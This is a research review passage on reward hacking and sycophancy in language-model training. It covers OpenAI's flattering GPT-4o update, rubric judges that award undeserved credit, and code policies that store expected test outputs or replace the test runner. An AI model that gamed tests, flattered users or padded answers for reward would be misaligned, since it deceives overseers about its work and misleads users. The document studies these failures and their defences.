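| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
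| Small-scale user tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it "slightly off" |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In user tests, people preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

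The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally without recording it as a test result.

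OpenAI had to decide whether subjective doubts were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

### Whether a veto would have helped

A rule requiring only that the update pass the offline evaluations, safety evaluations and user tests would presumably have approved it, since it did well on all three. The offline and safety evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. The user tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also supplied the new reward, so a model trained on that reward would tend to do well on them. This is a common-mode failure, because people's liking for flattery affected both the reward and the test.

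The expert testers judged the model on different grounds, so requiring their approval might well have delayed the release. This is also an inference, and it depends on the approval rule, because only some testers had doubts and a model that feels slightly off doesn't clearly fail. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't estimate how many good updates a veto would have blocked.

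A veto might not have stopped the previous update either. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described it as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG despite some flattery because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

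### Changes to the launch process

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user tests looked good. This moves its process closer to requiring an update to meet every condition, though the company still weighs the evidence and did not publish thresholds. It also added tests for sycophancy to its review and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

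In its first post, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. This could help with advice that disappoints people later. But if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return, it will need other checks, because HH did well on daily return. Commercial pressure to increase use also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

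### Sycophancy in later models

Later measurements suggest that OpenAI reduced open flattery. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that scored the intensity of praise, up to a maximum of 3, in 20-turn conversations with simulated users. Through the developer API, the average was 1.98 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5, which replaced it as the default model. In the ChatGPT app, the averages were 1.66 and 0.78. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so the GPT-4o figures probably describe other versions.

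Less obvious forms of sycophancy remained common. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The Decoder reports that the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that making the wording more neutral while keeping the content did not change the effect on participants. A release test that checks only for gushing language would therefore miss some of the harm.

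Results also depend on where researchers test a model. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and in most comparisons found more sycophancy in the consumer apps than through the programming interfaces. In one of the exceptions, they presented the same conflict from each person's side, and DeepSeek told both people they were in the right in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface but 43% in the app. Rankings can also reverse from one test to another. Of two established benchmarks that Klem and Peters discuss, one ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model and the other ranked it as the least.

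*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave in to a simulated user who kept insisting on a mistake for up to 25 turns. It used 100 questions based on false facts and 100 based on stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype, including a few in which it did not give the correct fact in its first answer.

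| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in to none of the simulated users in the first five turns but to one in five of them by the end, so a five-turn test would have given it a perfect score. The simulated users were more stubborn than most people, so these figures aren't estimates of how often models give in during ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though its verdicts matched a human annotator's in 88 of 100 sampled turns.

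## Rubrics with many criteria and one judge

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular request, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. This feedback is more specific than a thumbs-up, which doesn't show what the user liked about the answer. Developers use rubrics to train models on medical advice, scientific explanations and other tasks where no program can check the answer.

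The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Some criteria describe faults, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early source of the method, has a language model write the rubric and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Leaving out something essential is supposed to invalidate an answer, but when the score is a weighted share, the answer loses only that criterion's weight.

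### One rubric scored in two ways

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. The rubric has five criteria with a total weight of 10. The answer should tell the parent to seek urgent care (weight 3), explain why fever is more dangerous at this age (2), list warning signs (2), give advice on feeding (2) and describe how to measure the temperature (1).

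| Answer | Criteria the judge marks as met | Weighted share | Reward if all are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly sends the parent to hospital and explains why | Urgent care, explanation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Covers everything except urgent care | The other four | 0.7 | 0 |
| Clear and complete | All five | 1 | 1 |
| Says to call a doctor "if you are worried", which the judge accepts as urgent care | All five | 1 | 1 |
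| Meets all five, but gives the urgent advice after four pages of other text | All five | 1 | 1 |

Under the weighted share, the answer that never mentions urgent care scores higher than the brief one that gets the decision right. The conjunctive rule prevents this, but it gives both answers zero even though the brief one is much better. Long rubrics also make rewards rare under this rule. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains with medical rubrics that average about 30 criteria. If a policy had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 30 criteria, it would meet all of them only about 4% of the time.

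Neither rule catches the answers in the last two rows. The answer that says to call a doctor "if you are worried" benefits from a judge error. A better judge would correct the error, and the answer would then score 0.7 under the weighted share and 0 under the conjunctive rule. The judge marks the four-page answer correctly on every criterion, but the rubric lacks an important one, that urgent advice should come first, and a better judge would not fix that.

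### How many conditions a rubric contains

A single model usually marks all the criteria in a rubric, even though they look like separate conditions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had the judge grade the whole rubric in one call, as did Yang, Guo and colleagues.

Suppose a rubric has five criteria, and on each one the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad answers. Suppose also that half of these errors have a common cause, such as a confident tone that leads the judge to accept everything. About 5% of bad answers then pass all five criteria, compared with one in 100,000 if the errors were independent. Those 5% would still pass if the rubric had fifty criteria.

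A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences the marks for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this in twelve judge models that scored the same essays on several traits. After a statistical adjustment for real differences between the essays, the correlation between trait scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges. These values depend heavily on the adjustment method, so they aren't comparable with values from other studies.

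Some researchers recommend showing the judge one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests. Separating the criteria may not make marks much more accurate, though. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried it on medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either, because language models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

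The criteria also overlap. Yang, Guo and colleagues reproduce a rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its sixteen criteria fall into five groups of similar criteria. Four of the sixteen concern the anatomical causes of the injury, and one of those four requires only the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

To measure the overlap, the researchers took sixteen answers to each of eight science questions and recalculated the rewards with about half the criteria hidden. This removed only 20% of the variation in reward among answers to the same question. If the criteria had been uncorrelated, it would have removed about half. A good answer tends to meet many criteria at once, so some of this correlation is legitimate, and the figure doesn't measure how often the judge's errors coincide. But it does suggest that a rubric checks less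 than its number of criteria implies.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using two different judges in separate runs. They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the reward. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

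Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected. If an answer gains ten equally weighted credits and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Questions | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
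|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even without gaming, a judge that makes random errors would give some undeserved new credits. The rise in undeserved credits during training with GPT-4o-mini as judge is therefore better evidence of gaming than their level at any one time. Results on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, support this. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its gains. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in exploitation with the weaker judge.

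It is less clear how much gaming remained with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates conservative, because they count a credit as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. But in a separate comparison, GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' marks about as well as the panel models did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct.

The researchers also classified 53,447 undeserved credits by kind of mistake. In 33% of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. In another 21%, the answer merely addressed the right topic, and in 18% the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both.

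The judges' most common mistake was to pass a response that met only part of a criterion, despite explicit instructions to require all of it. This matters for conjunctive rules because a developer can put several requirements into one criterion, such as "names the drug and its dose", and rely on the judge to enforce them all. It would be safer to have the judge mark each requirement separately and let a program check that all the marks are positive.

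Checking every answer with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers would be if the policy had not seen the rubric. This gap should narrow as the policy learns to write such answers unaided. With the weaker judge, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until about the end of training. But because the calculation relies on the rubric, it can't reveal anything the rubric omits.

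### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge may have many biases, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. One judge scored answers against the rubric, and another added 0.5 to the score if an answer had a particular irrelevant feature. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and health questions. The table gives the training step at which gaming began.

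| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | No gaming | 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | No gaming |

The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers contained it early in training, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Self-praise was initially more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a bias can remain in a judge for hundreds of steps before a policy exploits it. A short trial run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

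The delay did not make self-praise less harmful. Training on health questions without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a language-model agent to find out when gaming began. It can read the requests, answers, rubrics and total rewards from a training log, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it started. The best version was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one case where it was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

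All six runs in this comparison involved gaming, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise false alarms. All the planted biases were judge errors, and an omission could be harder to find. The agent only detects gaming, so developers still have to correct the reward.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, to grade answers to questions outside the training set. Claude costs about twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it was too expensive to use for every training answer.

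For the largest model on medical questions, the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, but the score from Claude peaked at about 31% around step 240 and then declined. If Claude's marks were correct, by step 600 GPT-4o-mini was wrongly accepting 41.5% of all the criteria and wrongly rejecting 2.5%, so its errors overwhelmingly favoured the policy. On science questions, these figures were 43.4% and 0.1%.

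As a remedy, the researchers leave a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step. They leave out the same criteria for all answers to the same request, so the rewards for those answers remain comparable. A policy that has learned to satisfy "well organised" with a standard template then earns credit for the template only some of the time. The table compares the largest model's results with and without this remedy. The last two rows are averages over steps 400 to 600.

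| | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half hidden | Science, all criteria | Science, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score from Claude | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Late score from Claude | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, Claude's score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points when no criteria were hidden. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

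Nearly all of these results come from a single training run per setting. The researchers ran one medical setting twice and got late scores of 23.1% and 26.2%, so the two-point medical improvement in the table could be chance. The seven-point improvement in science is more convincing.

Hiding criteria at random works less well when they overlap. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group as a whole raised Claude's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

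This remedy addresses judge errors by reducing the gain from exploiting any one of them. It can't make up for a quality that the full rubric omits, because every selection of its criteria omits that quality too.

### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions by having the same panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer for 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer for 78.4% when it didn't.

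On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The instructions for judging without a rubric may have increased the difference, because they warned specifically against padding and long lists with mistakes. But the loss of accuracy would matter regardless of how much one values brevity.

The balance of the rubrics may explain why this happened. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only about 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria for including something that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is expected from Wang and Huang's theorem that an agent puts too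 little effort into unmeasured qualities. However, Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so their evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

Answers became worse overall with either judge, but on medical questions the decline was 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and only 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate judge. Judge errors therefore caused part of the harm, but a substantial part remained with the better judge.

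### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can look for omissions in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which language models attack a rubric and then repair it. An attacker tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France will give full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia.

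If the judge gives such an answer full marks, another model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks whether the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the criteria, and the method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewer model approves the new criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change. An attack succeeds only if the answer passes every criterion, so a conjunctive rule would also have rewarded each successful answer in full.

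The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. That figure fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer. In one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

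The repaired rubrics also led to better policies. Across three models and five measures of quality, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. On one test that corrects for length, a 3-billion-parameter model won 15.6% of comparisons against a reference model before training, 18.2% after training on the original rubrics and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones. This suggests the policy wasn't just writing longer answers, but it is indirect evidence about gaming. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether a more trusted score fell as training continued.

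RubricArmor mainly addresses omissions. It can also reduce judge errors, because the repaired criteria state the facts a judge needs to mark an answer. However, the attacker, the defect checker, the repairer and the reviewer were all the same language model with different instructions. If that model can't detect a certain kind of defect, every stage will probably miss it.

### Requiring criteria together

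Unlike these four studies, *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a policy with a reward that required every criterion, for instruction following. That policy scored 58.1 on the paper's own benchmark, compared with 53.6 for one rewarded for the share of criteria met and 55.7 for one trained on an equal mixture of the two rewards. The strict reward can therefore give a policy enough guidance to learn from. But the benchmark also emphasises meeting all the criteria, so the result doesn't show whether answers improved in ways the rubrics omit.

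*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a partial version on medical questions. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted share raised its score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria from physicians, which mostly concern whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

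The researchers then sorted the same criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if an answer met all of its criteria. This recovered about a third of the loss. But having the judge give one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of it, without a rule that criteria must be met together. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding up separate criteria than for requiring them together.

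Grouping also did little about omissions. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to existing answers, the reward fell by only 1.4 points with grouped criteria, while rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted the reward by about a point. They therefore gave each group a failure clause, which describes something that makes an answer fail the group whatever else it contains. With these clauses, adding the unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. A policy trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well above 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The method also relies on the judge to notice when part of a group is missing, and judges made most of their mistakes on this task in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues.

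Other methods make only the most important criteria compulsory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, and otherwise gives partial credit. *V-Rubrics* (2026) withholds credit when an answer has a fault that the rubric lists as a pitfall. If mentioning urgent care were an essential criterion in the example of the baby with a fever, the brief answer would keep its 0.5 and the one that omits urgent care would get nothing. The answer that the judge misread and the one that buries the urgent advice would still earn full marks.

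## Tests and answer checkers in code and mathematics

In mathematics and programming, a verifier can often replace the judge. It compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against a test suite, then gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if not. Researchers call training on this reward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A confident tone or flattery does not affect the result, but the verifier can still accept a wrong answer.

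A test suite is also a conjunctive rule, since a program usually has to pass every test to earn the reward.

### One function and three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, so that the list 7, 7, 3 gives 3. The reward depends on three tests, all visible to the policy. The last two columns of the table are hidden tests.

| Program | 3, 1, 2 gives 2 | 10, 5 gives 5 | 4, 8, 6, 1 gives 6 | Hidden: 9, 2, 5 gives 5 | Hidden: 7, 7, 3 gives 3 |
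|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second value | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stores the three expected answers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Sorts and takes the second value | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The second program looks up the list and returns the stored answer. This one trick passes all three tests, and passing a fourth visible test would only require storing a fourth answer, but the program would fail almost any hidden test.

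The third program has an ordinary mistake that appears only when a list's largest value is repeated. If each test is a list of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000, about 0.15% of the lists will have such a repeat, so a hundred tests would have only about a 14% chance of catching the mistake.

Failing a hidden test is therefore weak evidence of gaming. In one of its settings, *SimHack* (2026) counts a program as gaming only if it passes every example in the prompt and no hidden test. This criterion would flag the stored answers but not the sorting mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows the model up to three tests per problem and hides the rest. A monitor then checks whether a program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed results. The gaming rate covers only programs that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any would look honest.

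Hidden tests also have to be protected from tampering by the program, because adding tests doesn't help if the program can replace the code that runs them. In the other setting of *SimHack*, the model can write its own version of the function that runs the tests, which the checker then uses.

### Three tests or a hundred

A verifier's random mistakes tend to average out over training, but a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such gaps affect a model during training.

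Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems from a public collection. In one version, the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem. In the other, about 105 automatically generated tests per problem replaced the originals. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version five times.

The original tests inflated the reward by about 8.4 percentage points. The larger, generated suite measured performance more accurately, but the model trained with it did only 0.2 points better on new problems than the model trained with the original tests. Zhang's statistical upper limit for the difference was 0.75 points.

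The false passes seem to have been mostly mistakes like the one in the sorting program. Their share of the rewarded programs stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes and confirmed bugs in about 48%. The other programs were not clearly wrong.

Zhang could also predict where false passes would occur by sampling sixteen programs per problem from the model before training and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. The ranking of problems by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false passes during training. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results. The models were small and the main runs lasted only 400 steps, so models that are larger or trained for longer might still find exploits.

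### When false passes take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on a flawed verifier makes a model worse. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so that

correct answers = acceptance rate × (1 − share of false passes among accepted answers).

Suppose the verifier initially accepts half of all answers, and a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong. The policy is then correct 40% of the time. If training raises the acceptance rate to 80% but also raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong to 60%, the policy is correct only 32% of the time, although its reward has gone up.

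In their analysis, the share of false passes grows whenever

leakage + q × d² > 0.

Here q is the current share of false passes, and d measures the difference between the parameter changes that favour false passes and those that favour correct answers. The second term is never negative. It arises because training reinforces false passes in proportion to how common they are, so an increase in their share can lead to further increases.

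Leakage can be positive or negative. Suppose correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and false passes are shorter still. Training then favours shorter answers, and so favours false passes even over correct answers. If false passes were instead longer than rejected answers, the same preference for short answers would disfavour them.

In a simulation, correctness rose along with the reward when false passes made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

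### What the verifier's feedback can't correct

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal false passes. Suppose a verifier gives the same rewards in two cases, but every answer it accepts is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training then proceeds identically and leaves the same record, so a monitor that relies only on this record must raise an alarm equally often in both.

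The same argument applies to fixing the problem. Without outside information, either of two answers the verifier accepts could be the correct one. Any adjustment guaranteed to suppress the wrong answer if the first is correct would suppress the correct answer if the second is. Neither KL penalties nor more feedback from the same verifier avoids this.

These results concern guarantees, so a monitor can still do well if it uses outside knowledge, for example that a good program shouldn't contain the expected test results. The language-model agent that looked for shortcuts in rubric training logs had this kind of knowledge.

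Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness. Training then makes the false passes this finds less likely, but removes any part of that adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. If false passes become rarer and the adjustment leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, correct answers must become more common.

They tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

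Independent audits were thus very effective here, even though they covered only some of the answers. But the audits made no mistakes, and the researchers had planted one easy exploit that a small sample was almost certain to include. Rarer exploits would be harder to catch, as would errors that the audits shared with the verifier.

### A wrong answer accepted on many problems

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found that the harm done by a verifier's errors depends both on how often it errs and on whether it accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. They trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 multiplications of two numbers from 2 to 9. There were only 100 possible answers, 00 to 99, so they could calculate the probability of each one exactly.

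For every problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Versions of the experiment ranged from a different wrong answer for each of the 64 problems to the same one for all of them. The verifier's error rate was the same in every version. Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the rewarded answers, averaged over problems.

| | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one wrong answer |
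|---|---|---|
| False passes after training | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Correct answers after training | 97.4% | 84.0% |

This happens because training compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. Suppose the policy currently earns the reward 70% of the time and gives the answer 37 equally often on every problem. Where the verifier accepts 37, its reward is 0.3 above average, and where the verifier rejects it, 0.7 below. If the verifier accepts it on a fraction u of the problems, the overall push is

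u × 0.3 − (1 − u) × 0.7 = u − 0.7.

All problems use the same network, so when the verifier rejects 37 on most of them, 37 becomes less likely even on the problems where the verifier accepts it. If u is 0.5 and the policy earns the reward only 30% of the time, training now decreases the probability of 37, which it would otherwise have increased. The calculation shows only a tendency, because it leaves out other effects that the researchers found to be about as large. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

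The ten runs ended with an average of 16.0% false passes, but they ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median of 11% was below the starting level. At the next higher learning rate, where each update is larger, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs and raised false passes by an average of 60 percentage points, while the individual wrong answers still became rarer.

This affects which errors to fix first. In another test, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on every problem, one shared across problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared answer left the policy correct 98.7% of the time, while removing all the problem-specific ones left it correct 90.9% of the time, although both repairs eliminated the same number of errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the difference wasn't visible in the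 reward.

Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this may explain why Zhang saw no growth in false passes, since gaps in test suites differ from problem to problem, while editing the test file works on every problem. They have not tested this on larger language models. Storing the expected answers is an intermediate case, because the method is the same for every problem but the text differs. Their experiment can't show whether such a method would spread, because they counted only identical answers as shared.

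### Lenient checkers compared with an exact one

Outside mathematics and code, a checker often only roughly measures correctness, and nobody can measure its error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where that error can be measured. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can work out exactly which features matter.

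The exact score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a complete reason that the explanation cites). The researchers then made seven kinds of flawed checker and trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each for 150 steps. The model's exact score before this training was 0.731. Two values in the table come from two runs.

| Checker used for the reward | Exact score after training |
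|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
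| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The second checker in the table is too lenient, because citing extra features never lowers the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. In the first of the two runs, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The recall-only checker led to the same exploit. With the checker that tested only the decision, every answer soon earned full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

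Padding also shows how two conditions can complement each other. If exactly three features matter, citing eight that include them gives perfect recall but a precision of only 3/8, while citing just one of the three gives perfect precision but a recall of 1/3. Because the easiest way to exploit each measure scores badly on the other, the researchers recommend adding a precision term to rewards of this kind. The two measures are like the programming methods in Littlewood and Miller's model that have trouble with different inputs.

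They could largely predict the kind of damage before training by giving each checker pairs of prepared explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The lenient checker preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of pairs, and the checker that looked only at the decision did so in 50.4%, no better than chance. At the same rate of misranking, checkers that overestimated quality did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underestimated it. The language-model judge ranked explanations fairly well and slightly underestimated their quality, which fits the finding that it did no harm, though that finding comes from a single run.

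When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the lenient checker again lowered the exact score in all ten settings, clearly in seven. The drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. They could not explain the difference, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Checking the format as well as the answer

One way to strengthen an answer checker is to add conditions on how the model reaches its answer. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. They told the model to reason in one marked section and give its choice in another. Some models instead stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or reasoned outside it. Their reward was

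correctness − 0.5 × penalty for revealing the answer − 0.3 × penalty for structure.

The correctness score is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. One penalty, of at most 1, applies if the reasoning closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". A second applies if too many words come before the reasoning section.

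The first term partly requires two conditions together, but it is combined with the penalties in a weighted sum. A correct answer without reasoning can therefore lose at most half a point to the first penalty, and it still scores higher than a carefully reasoned wrong answer.

The researchers trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that broke the format rules, on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another.

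| Model and questions | Original model | Trained without the penalties | Trained with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same source | 60 | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen, other source | 57 | 45 | 20 |
| Llama, same source | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama, other source | 30 | 32 | 36 |

The penalties worked well for Qwen without reducing its accuracy. For Llama, they helped on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones violations rose and accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

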